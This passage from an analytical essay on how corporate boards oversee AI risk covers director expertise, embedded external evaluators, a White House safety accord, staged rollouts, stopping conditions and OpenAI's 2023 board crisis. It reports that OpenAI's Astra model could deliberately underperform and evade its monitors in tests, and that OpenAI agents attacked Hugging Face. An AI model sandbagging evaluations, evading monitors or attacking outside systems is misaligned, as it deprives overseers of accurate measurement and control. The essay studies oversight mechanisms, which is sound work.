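Disclosure can't show how long a committee spends on AI, whether bad news reaches it, or whether it has ever changed a decision. A director can find out by asking for the last safety finding that made the company do something it didn't want to do. If nobody can name one after several years of rapid growth, the company may have been lucky, or the findings may not be reaching the committee.

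### Counting experts

A director with technical knowledge is more likely to notice that a phrase such as "occasional inaccuracies" needs a follow-up question. Estimates of how many boards have such a director depend on the counting method. ISS found that 481 of the 3,048 companies it studied, or 16%, disclosed at least one director with specialised AI skills, and at least 128 of them had two or more. If the average board has ten members, these directors make up only about 2% of all directors.

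Counts for the S&P 500 vary even more, with one finding AI expertise in under 3% of directors and another finding AI skills in about a fifth. Both can be right if they count different things. If one board in five had a single specialist among its eleven members, fewer than 2% of directors would be specialists. The definitions might also differ, since "skills" might include taking a training course or having run a company that bought AI, while "expertise" might require a career in the field.

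Companies also write their own descriptions of their directors, and some leave out the directors' skills. Of Wenger's three companies, only Lockheed identified directors with AI expertise. Meta's proxy statement gave no information about directors' skills, so a count based on proxy statements would miss any AI expert on its board. Citigroup named no AI experts but trains its directors in AI.

It is harder to show that directors' AI expertise improves anything. Within the five industries where AI skills are most common on boards, ISS found that companies with AI-skilled directors were more likely to have AI policies. The directors may have asked for the policies, but a company that relies heavily on AI has reason to want both, and it may recruit an expert because it has already decided to take AI seriously. A policy also does not necessarily make a company's products safer.

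Lockheed had no shareholder proposals about AI in 2025, while Meta had several. Wenger suggests that Lockheed's thorough disclosure and contact with investors may explain this. That is possible, but campaigners also have more reason to file proposals at a company whose chatbots talk to children than at one that sells military aircraft.

Better evidence would come from comparing similar companies, some of whose boards gained or lost an AI expert for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a director's sudden death. Even then, incident counts alone could mislead, because a good expert might get the company to find and record more incidents, which would make her board look worse for the first year or two.

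Boards still have good reason to include someone who understands the technology. She can explain why 1,000 reworded tests are not 1,000 separate ones. But ISS warns that relying on a single expert leaves the company exposed if she leaves, and her colleagues may stop asking questions because they assume she has asked them. She may also lack the relevant expertise. A director who has trained large models might miss a problem in the insurer's ten transcripts that someone who has spent years settling flood claims would spot at once.

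### What external evaluators can see

An external evaluator, which tests a company's AI systems or checks its safety controls, can give the board knowledge it lacks. The evaluator's staff don't earn bonuses from the product, and if they can publish, management has a harder time hiding what they find. Their usefulness depends on what they can see, whom they can question and who can change their report.

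Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is probably the most generous so far. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

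METR can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Privacy is a good reason to keep customers' conversations from outsiders, but a slow harm to customers would appear in those conversations first.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four assessors, including METR.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
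|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses the staff it can interview |
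| METR at OpenAI | Unintended behaviour in one large training run, and OpenAI's monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests | Sees only models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to each other. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the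 assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's criticism rests largely on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four groups are credible and their investigations valuable, and he credits OpenAI for letting them in when nobody forced it to. He also thinks the programme clearly falls short of Altman's promise, and that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI replies that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

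Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a finding can go unpublished even when an outside evaluator works inside the company. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In return, Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this an essential part of the agreement. This is useful because readers who know what Apollo couldn't check will put less trust in a clean result.

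OpenAI's board could insist that the unredacted report, rather than the public version, be sent directly to a committee before management comments on it. It could also ask to meet the evaluators without executives present. Neither step would put trade secrets at risk, since directors already have a duty to protect them.

Evaluators can also have too much to read. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated and spent six days on site in total. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An outside investigation can therefore omit a finding when summarising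 the evidence, just as a manager can.

### When the company chooses and pays its checker

An evaluator that depends on a company for work has a reason to keep it happy. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic says evaluators need independence and shouldn't hold equity in the companies they evaluate. But an evaluator with no equity in a company can still lose a lot of business by offending it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial dealings with the developers they assess.

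Removing the fee helps only partly. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, but it would still decide which ones to let in. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR fails as a check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks accounting rules would probably disqualify an auditor in that position. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has given METR.

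Gyges wrote in September, before METR and Anthropic published their terms. Those terms let METR publish without a veto, which answers some of his objection. Ending the arrangement after a critical report would also look terrible. But he is right that METR can't make Anthropic do anything. It can only tell people what it has found, so its value depends on whether the directors, or someone else with power over the company, act on the findings.

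A board can make the evaluator more independent of management by choosing it directly. An independent committee could agree the scope and fee, sign a multi-year contract and keep the sole right to end it, so management couldn't replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. But the company would still pay the evaluator, and directors who hold a lot of its stock might also prefer a friendly one. A pooled industry fund, or a regulator that assigned evaluators, would handle these conflicts of interest better than any single board could.

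None of these evaluators would find the insurer's problem. Even if METR showed that the underlying model doesn't deceive its developers, the assistant could still misread a flood exclusion. The insurer can ask its supplier for published evaluations, including what the evaluators couldn't check. It also needs somebody who knows insurance to test the assistant on the insurer's own policies. This would cost far less than stationing six researchers inside a developer, and it wouldn't require access to the developer's secrets.

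### The White House accord

Six AI companies have promised to adopt several of these remedies together. On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers, which apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models:

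1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and makes sure that problems get fixed.

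The most useful detail is in the fourth layer, where the committee receives reports from "the teams operating the controls" as well as from the auditors, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). At the insurer, this would mean that the people who read the transcripts reported directly to the board, so nobody in between could summarize ten false promises as "occasional inaccuracies". But the accord doesn't cover the insurer, and the dangers it names, like those in California's law, are mostly sudden.

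The main criticism of the accord is that nobody has to comply with it. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring treats it as light regulation built on "self-policing". The accord also has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose an auditor and a test that suit it. Critics in the CNBC report compare letting AI companies write the rules to asking the biggest banks to protect everyone from a financial crisis.

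Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reasonably called the accord a significant positive step. Since September, a director who wants an external evaluator no longer has to argue for one from scratch, because she can ask why the company hasn't done what its chief executive agreed to. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn these measures into law as the technology develops. Until then, a company can break its promise with few consequences, so the accord is weaker than a law, particularly when a rival is about to release a better model.

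Anthropic and OpenAI have both described their use of external evaluators as part of how they keep the accord. Anthropic's board already had a safety and risk committee, and Meta already had a committee whose remit includes AI, but this doesn't show that either committee gets the reports the accord describes. Google, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now appears in place of xAI, joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta at a meeting with officials on 3 December to set dates.

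According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Management could therefore hire the auditor a month before the committee first meets, and the company could still meet every deadline. Directors who want to choose the auditor themselves would have to act before the end of December.

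## Approving a system in stages

A board can approve the insurer's assistant in stages instead of giving it to every customer at once or withdrawing it. A staged release extends a system to more users or uses in steps, each needing fresh approval. This gives auditors and evaluators time to report before the company depends on the system. The approach is often sensible, but it works only if an early step can reveal the harm that worries the directors.

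### The value of keeping a choice open

The insurer could withdraw the assistant this year and probably bring it back next year, but it can't undo a false promise of flood cover once a customer's home has flooded.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this difference in 1974, using the example of developing a natural area. If a company floods a valley, nobody can restore it if people later realise how much they valued it. Arrow and Fisher showed that someone who expects to learn more should demand a higher return from an irreversible choice, even if she doesn't mind risk. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, applies similar reasoning to business investment. A company that could invest now or later holds something like a financial option, which it uses up by investing. It should therefore invest only if the project is worth at least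 its cost plus the value of the option.

Option value is the extra value of being able to decide later, with better information. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the choice is hard to reverse, and useful information is coming. The company must also be willing to act on that information, because a pilot wastes money if no result would change the board's mind.

Losses from delay can also be irreversible. Customers who sign up with a rival's assistant during the pilot may never come back, and a developer that waits may miss the period when large companies choose suppliers.

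How a developer releases a model also affects whether it can withdraw the model later. It can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, treats some kinds of misuse as relatively low-stakes when customers can reach a model only through the developer, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before it grows and the developer can then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for misuse that people notice, but much less so for a harm that takes five years to appear.

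### What a pilot is worth

Suppose the insurer's directors put the chance of a defect at 2%. In millions of dollars, undiscounted, five years of full release are worth:

250 − 2% × 6,000 = 130

The alternative is a one-year pilot on 5% of customers, followed by four years of full service if the pilot finds nothing. The pilot earns 2.5, and a defect would cost 300 during it. Assume that the pilot never raises a false alarm and that a defect it misses would still cost 6,000 afterwards. If D is the chance that the pilot detects a defect:

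value of the staged plan = 2.5 − 2% × 300 + 98% × 200 + 2% × (1 − D) × (200 − 6,000)

This simplifies to 76.5 + 116 × D.

| Chance of detecting a defect | Value of the staged plan | Compared with full release |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.5 | −53.5 |
| 46% | about 130 | about 0 |
| 80% | about 169 | about +39 |
| 100% | 192.5 | +62.5 |

The pilot costs the company 53.5 whatever the result, with 47.5 in lost profit from customers who had to wait and 6 in expected losses. It also gives the company the chance to stop, which is worth about 93 with 80% detection, well above the pilot's cost. On expected value alone, the company would do better to release the assistant to everyone at once if detection were below about 46%.

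A pilot is therefore a poor safeguard against harm that surfaces in year five. If the company only waits for complaints, a one-year pilot will almost certainly miss it. The directors would pay 53.5 for a year without complaints, which would not show whether the system was safe.

They can improve the odds of detecting a problem by searching the pilot's transcripts. At a million conversations a year, a pilot on 5% of customers produces about 50,000. If a false promise occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the pilot should contain about five. Reading every transcript, at five minutes each, would take two or three people a year. Their salaries would be small compared with the 11.6 million dollars that each extra ten percentage points of detection is worth.

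The company could also shorten the pilot, because most of its cost comes from delay. A three-month pilot would need to detect only about 16% of defects to be worthwhile, assuming a defect still cost 300 during the pilot. A short pilot with many reviewers is usually better than a long one in which the company waits for problems to appear.

False alarms matter less than a product team might fear. If the pilot caught 80% of unsound assistants, it would be worthwhile as long as it wrongly rejected fewer than about one in five sound ones.

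The chance of a defect matters more. If it were below about 1.1%, even a pilot with an 80% chance of detecting the defect would cost more than it saved. But the staged plan has a positive expected value until the chance of a defect reaches about 12%, compared with 4.2% for full release. A pilot can therefore justify going ahead with a system that the board should otherwise refuse.

Expected value also leaves out the pilot's effect on the insurer's chance of survival. A pilot that detects 80% of defects cuts the chance of the $6 billion loss from 2% to 0.4%, and the insurer could survive the $300 million that a defect might cost during the pilot. Directors who worry about ruin could reasonably accept a pilot that detects somewhat less than 46% of defects.

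### Approvals that expire

Most approvals last until somebody objects. A board can instead approve a system until a set date or event, after which the company must stop or restrict it unless the board renews the approval. The insurer's board, for example, could approve the assistant for twelve months or until the supplier replaces the model, whichever comes first. The executive who runs the assistant would then have to argue for keeping it, and an employee with doubts would not have to persuade the company to give up $50 million a year.

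Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a set of voluntary rules for models that could cause severe harm, OpenAI uses certain events to trigger new safety assessments. Existing safety reports may no longer cover a model after OpenAI significantly changes how it offers the model, such as by publishing its weights or letting customers train it further. An update that makes a model unexpectedly more capable also requires a new assessment. OpenAI's staff run the tests, and an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a change qualifies when this is unclear.

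Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every model the company offers the public at that time and explains whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. A regular review like this is weaker than an approval that expires, because the models stay in service while the company writes the report.

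OpenAI has since added approvals at fixed points in a model's development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because AI models are harder to reason about than aircraft.

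If an approval expires when a system changes significantly, a product team can avoid the expiry by splitting one large change into several that look minor. A company can also lengthen the interval between reviews. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval for comprehensive assessments of improvements made after a model's initial training from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over more thorough ones. That may well be true, and two careful reviews a year are probably better than four hurried ones. But a team that wanted less scrutiny could give the same reason, so directors should ask the testers whether it is true before agreeing to a longer interval.

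Expiry can also fail because nobody believes the company will switch the system off. If the alternative is to close a service that every customer uses, the board will almost certainly renew. The insurer could avoid this by having the assistant revert at expiry to its limited version, which passes questions about cover to staff. Based on the earlier figures for weak rivals, reverting would cost about $1.7 million a month in profit, compared with $4.2 million for a full withdrawal, so the executive would have to take the deadline seriously.

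### Limits on scale and use

The 5% pilot limits scale, and sending questions about cover to staff limits use. Developers also limit who can use a model. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved customers of the same programme over the following weeks.

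OpenAI chooses these customers and decides when to admit more. Starting with a few is sensible, but a timetable is a useful safeguard only if early results can delay it. However, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and each week of delay could leave similar flaws for attackers to find.

Some users will try to get around a limit. A vetted customer might share its access, and a banned user might open a new account. OpenAI's framework suggests checking how well identity controls stop banned users from returning in large numbers.

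At the insurer, a limit could fail even if nobody cheats. A customer might ask whether she will "be all right" if the river rises, and the assistant might not recognise this as a question about cover. Someone outside the product team should therefore count how often the assistant answers such questions instead of passing them on.

Limits can also grow gradually. The sales department might ask to extend the pilot from 5% to 8% of customers for a campaign, and then to 12% because the campaign went well. Neither request seems worth a board meeting. The board could instead base the limit on the possible loss, as calculated by the finance department. If the directors required new approval before the possible loss exceeded $500 million, a quarter of the company's equity, the pilot could reach about 8% of customers before it needed their approval again.

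### Stopping conditions

A stopping condition is a finding that requires the company to pause or withdraw a system. Directors should set the condition before launch because the company will later know exactly how much a pause would cost. They need to agree on a number, who measures it and who can stop the system.

Suppose reviewers who report to internal audit read 500 random transcripts a month, and the assistant must stop answering questions about cover if three or more contain a false promise. If 2% of all conversations contain a false promise, the rule would almost certainly stop the assistant in the first month. If only 0.1% do, which the board might tolerate, there is still about a one-in-six chance that the rule would stop it at least once in a year.

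Raising the trigger to five would almost eliminate these false alarms. But the rule would then miss a 1% fault rate in about 44% of months, compared with about 12% under the lower trigger. Neither trigger is obviously right. The board should choose between them before launch, when management has less reason to prefer the higher one.

AI developers usually base their conditions on what a model can do. METR (2025) describes conditions for halting deployment as a common element of developers' safety policies, but notes that there is no agreement on what level of risk is acceptable.

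OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level it needs them during development as well, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

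OpenAI's own staff measure these abilities, mostly with automated tests at first, and report to the Safety Advisory Group. The group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without the group's advice. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision, but this power is useful only if the directors learn of the decision in time.

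The company can relax or avoid these conditions in several ways. It uses both automated scores and "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a level. Relying on judgment is partly sensible, because a fixed test can be wrong, but it lets people argue about the result after they have seen it.

OpenAI also sets the standard for resuming development after a halt. According to the critique on GreaterWrong, it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse would have to provide. Under the original rules, as summarised in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, the company would stop developing a model that was still rated Critical with safeguards in place, until further safeguards reduced the risk to High. The 2025 version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more room for judgement.

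OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it in August 2026, when its Astra model might already have reached that level. A company that sets its safety standard while a valuable model waits for approval has lost much of the benefit of setting it in advance, even though there are good reasons to revise rules that predate the systems they govern.

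A model might also distort the measurement by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without being caught in tests where researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But a low test score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model can hide what it can do.

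OpenAI has a better-designed condition for activity during training and testing, because unresolved doubt leads to a pause. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI can also stop research systems from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

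Neither this rule nor the framework would do much about slow harm. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if it is measurable and severe, and its effects are immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through other policies. If a chatbot gradually made teenagers lonelier, no stopping condition in the framework would clearly apply. A board that worries about such harm needs to set its own condition, perhaps based on a yearly comparison with a holdout group.

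### Anthropic's narrower pledge to pause

A company can replace a stopping condition openly and with a serious argument, as Anthropic did. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with one that depends on what its competitors do.

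Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but this promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

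Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic could still choose to delay, but it has no duty to stop, and commercial pressure is strongest in a close race. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic's reason is that the overall danger depends on every developer. It argues that if one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

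Critics reply that a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is expensive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all developers' safety commitments worthless. If Anthropic can't promise to stop, other companies have an excuse not to promise it either.

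*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is a personal defence of the change by someone who does not speak for Anthropic. It points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post also concedes that people could easily have thought the policy was binding.

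The defence is right about the wording, but the critics are right that it gave limited protection. When a company can rewrite its own stopping condition, the protection depends on the procedure for rewriting it. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A board that wanted its promise to last could require 90 days' notice before any loosening and refuse to apply looser terms to models already in development.

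| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures the risk | Its own staff | Its own experts, with separate internal reviewers |
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the board can do | Reverse a decision | Approve policy changes and, in some cases, risk reports |
| How rivals affect the rules | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Promises to delay only when it leads or when its competitors are careful |

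OpenAI sets conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to a rival's actions. It must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more careful than the rival. These conditions help, but the whole industry's standard can still fall if each company only has to be slightly more careful than the worst one.

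Both developers keep separate documents to meet their legal obligations. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework goes further than current law in some respects. Directors should therefore check whether a promise to halt appears in a document a regulator can enforce, or only in one the company can amend.

### Whether a company gains anything by stopping alone

Anthropic's reasoning is a version of a general argument against unilateral restraint. According to this argument, a company that stops loses revenue immediately, and its customers go to competitors whose systems may be worse. The harm therefore happens anyway, and the company loses influence it might have used to make the industry safer.

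How well this argument works depends on what produces the risk. Suppose three developers each run a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the danger depends on how many companies build such models, one company's withdrawal lowers the total risk from about 3% to about 2%, a large improvement. If the danger depends on how much people use the models, and all the company's customers move to its rivals, its withdrawal does not reduce the risk.

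The insurer's directors can't make much use of the argument. Even if every customer moved to a rival with the same defect, the insurer would no longer be promising cover it couldn't afford, and its shareholders would avoid a possible $2 billion loss. The same is true of much of the harm that a deployer's AI does to its own customers.

The argument for continuing because rivals will is strongest for a frontier developer whose model might help someone start a pandemic, since stopping would not protect even its own employees from a rival's model. But each rival can reason the same way. If they would all prefer that everyone stopped, but each continues because it expects the others to, this reasoning helps produce an outcome that none of them wanted.

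A pause can be partial. A developer can keep selling its existing models and continue its safety research while it delays the next model. When OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems after the Hugging Face attack, it prioritized safety and alignment work.

Developers have paused briefly without waiting for their competitors. OpenAI's halt in September 2026 lasted 11 days, according to IT之家. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic says was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. These pauses show that a company can stop alone for several weeks, but they are weak evidence about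 whether it could stop for a year or more, when customers would have time to leave.

Shared stopping conditions would address the competitive disadvantage of caution better than persuading one company to stop alone. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common standards that would require companies to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models passed a set level of ability. Cautious companies would then no longer be at a disadvantage. The proposal does not specify how the standards would be enforced.

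Measurement is another difficulty. OpenAI favours a measure called perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If outsiders can't check the measure, a board that agrees to stop at a shared limit has to trust its competitors to report when they reach it.

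## Whether a board can stop a profitable system

A stopping condition protects people only if someone can enforce it. Suppose the insurer's reviewers find three false promises in a month, the executive who runs the assistant disputes the count, and the chief executive sides with her. To stop the assistant, the directors need the legal right to overrule management and must hear about the dispute while stopping would still help. They also need enough support from staff, investors and business partners for the decision to last.

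The legal right to stop a profitable system is usually the easy part. On a seven-member Delaware board, three votes can be enough to switch off the assistant at a thinly attended meeting, but the other four directors could switch it back on at the next one.

### OpenAI's board removes its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. The board had unusually strong formal power because a nonprofit controlled the company, so no shareholders could vote the directors out. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, had no seat on the board, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*.

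The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Helen Toner, one of the four, later told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the directors no longer trusted him and weren't getting the information they needed to do their job. In SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she says she learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched.

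More detail emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and another of the four, had been concerned about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He had collected 70 pages of internal messages for the other directors and, fearing Altman, sent them in a form that would disappear, according to a New Yorker investigation described in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, testified that he told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

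Altman defended himself in court as an honest and trustworthy businessman (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The jury sided with him and OpenAI (KTVU, 2026, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*). But Musk's case was about whether Altman and OpenAI had abandoned the company's charitable mission, so the verdict didn't settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

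OpenAI had already commissioned its own review from the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in March 2024. The firm blamed a breakdown in trust and found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal. It concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not obliged them to remove him. It also criticised them for acting quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or letting Altman respond. The review began after Altman had returned as chief executive, and OpenAI published only a summary. The main finding is still compatible with Toner's account, because directors who can't trust what management tells them can't judge whether a product is safe, even if they know of nothing wrong with it.

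Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Investors also pressed for his return. Toner and two of the other directors who had voted against him left the board.

Many of the employees had money at stake because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They may also have admired Altman, and the board had given them almost no reason to think he deserved to be fired. Nobody can now tell how much each motive mattered, but the directors could easily have explained their decision better.

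The episode shows that formal power may give a board little control over an AI developer. Much of the company's value depended on a few hundred people who could leave together, and Microsoft could make their threat credible even though it had no vote on the board. An insurer's board is less exposed to this risk because claims staff are unlikely to follow a dismissed executive to the company that supplies the chatbot.

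The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman is weaker evidence about whether a board can stop a product, because the directors never tried to. They removed a popular chief executive in a way that seemed to threaten everyone's job. A two-month delay to a model would have annoyed many of the same employees but given them little reason to resign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, says she would "of course" vote the same way again. She also argues that people are in serious trouble if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026).

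Investors soon gained more formal leverage. Mint reports that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company converted to a more traditional business. A board that refused the conversion would have had to find a way to repay the investors.

### The committee that can delay a release

OpenAI's new board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was one of its four leaders, and it could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). That September the company reorganised the committee under Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, and Altman was no longer a member. The Decoder reported that the committee and the full board could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

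The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation that the Foundation controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the restructuring. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the concessions his office obtained would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety.

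Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of the restructuring, lists 20 concessions. Several of them bear directly on whether directors can stop a product:

- When the company's directors decide a safety or security matter, they must consider only its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and can halt a release.
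- Its chair sits only on the Foundation's board but may observe the company's board meetings.
- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

The mission-only rule is stricter than the balancing that an ordinary public benefit corporation must do. Under OpenAI's rule, the insurer's board would have to ignore the $250 million entirely when it considered the false promises.

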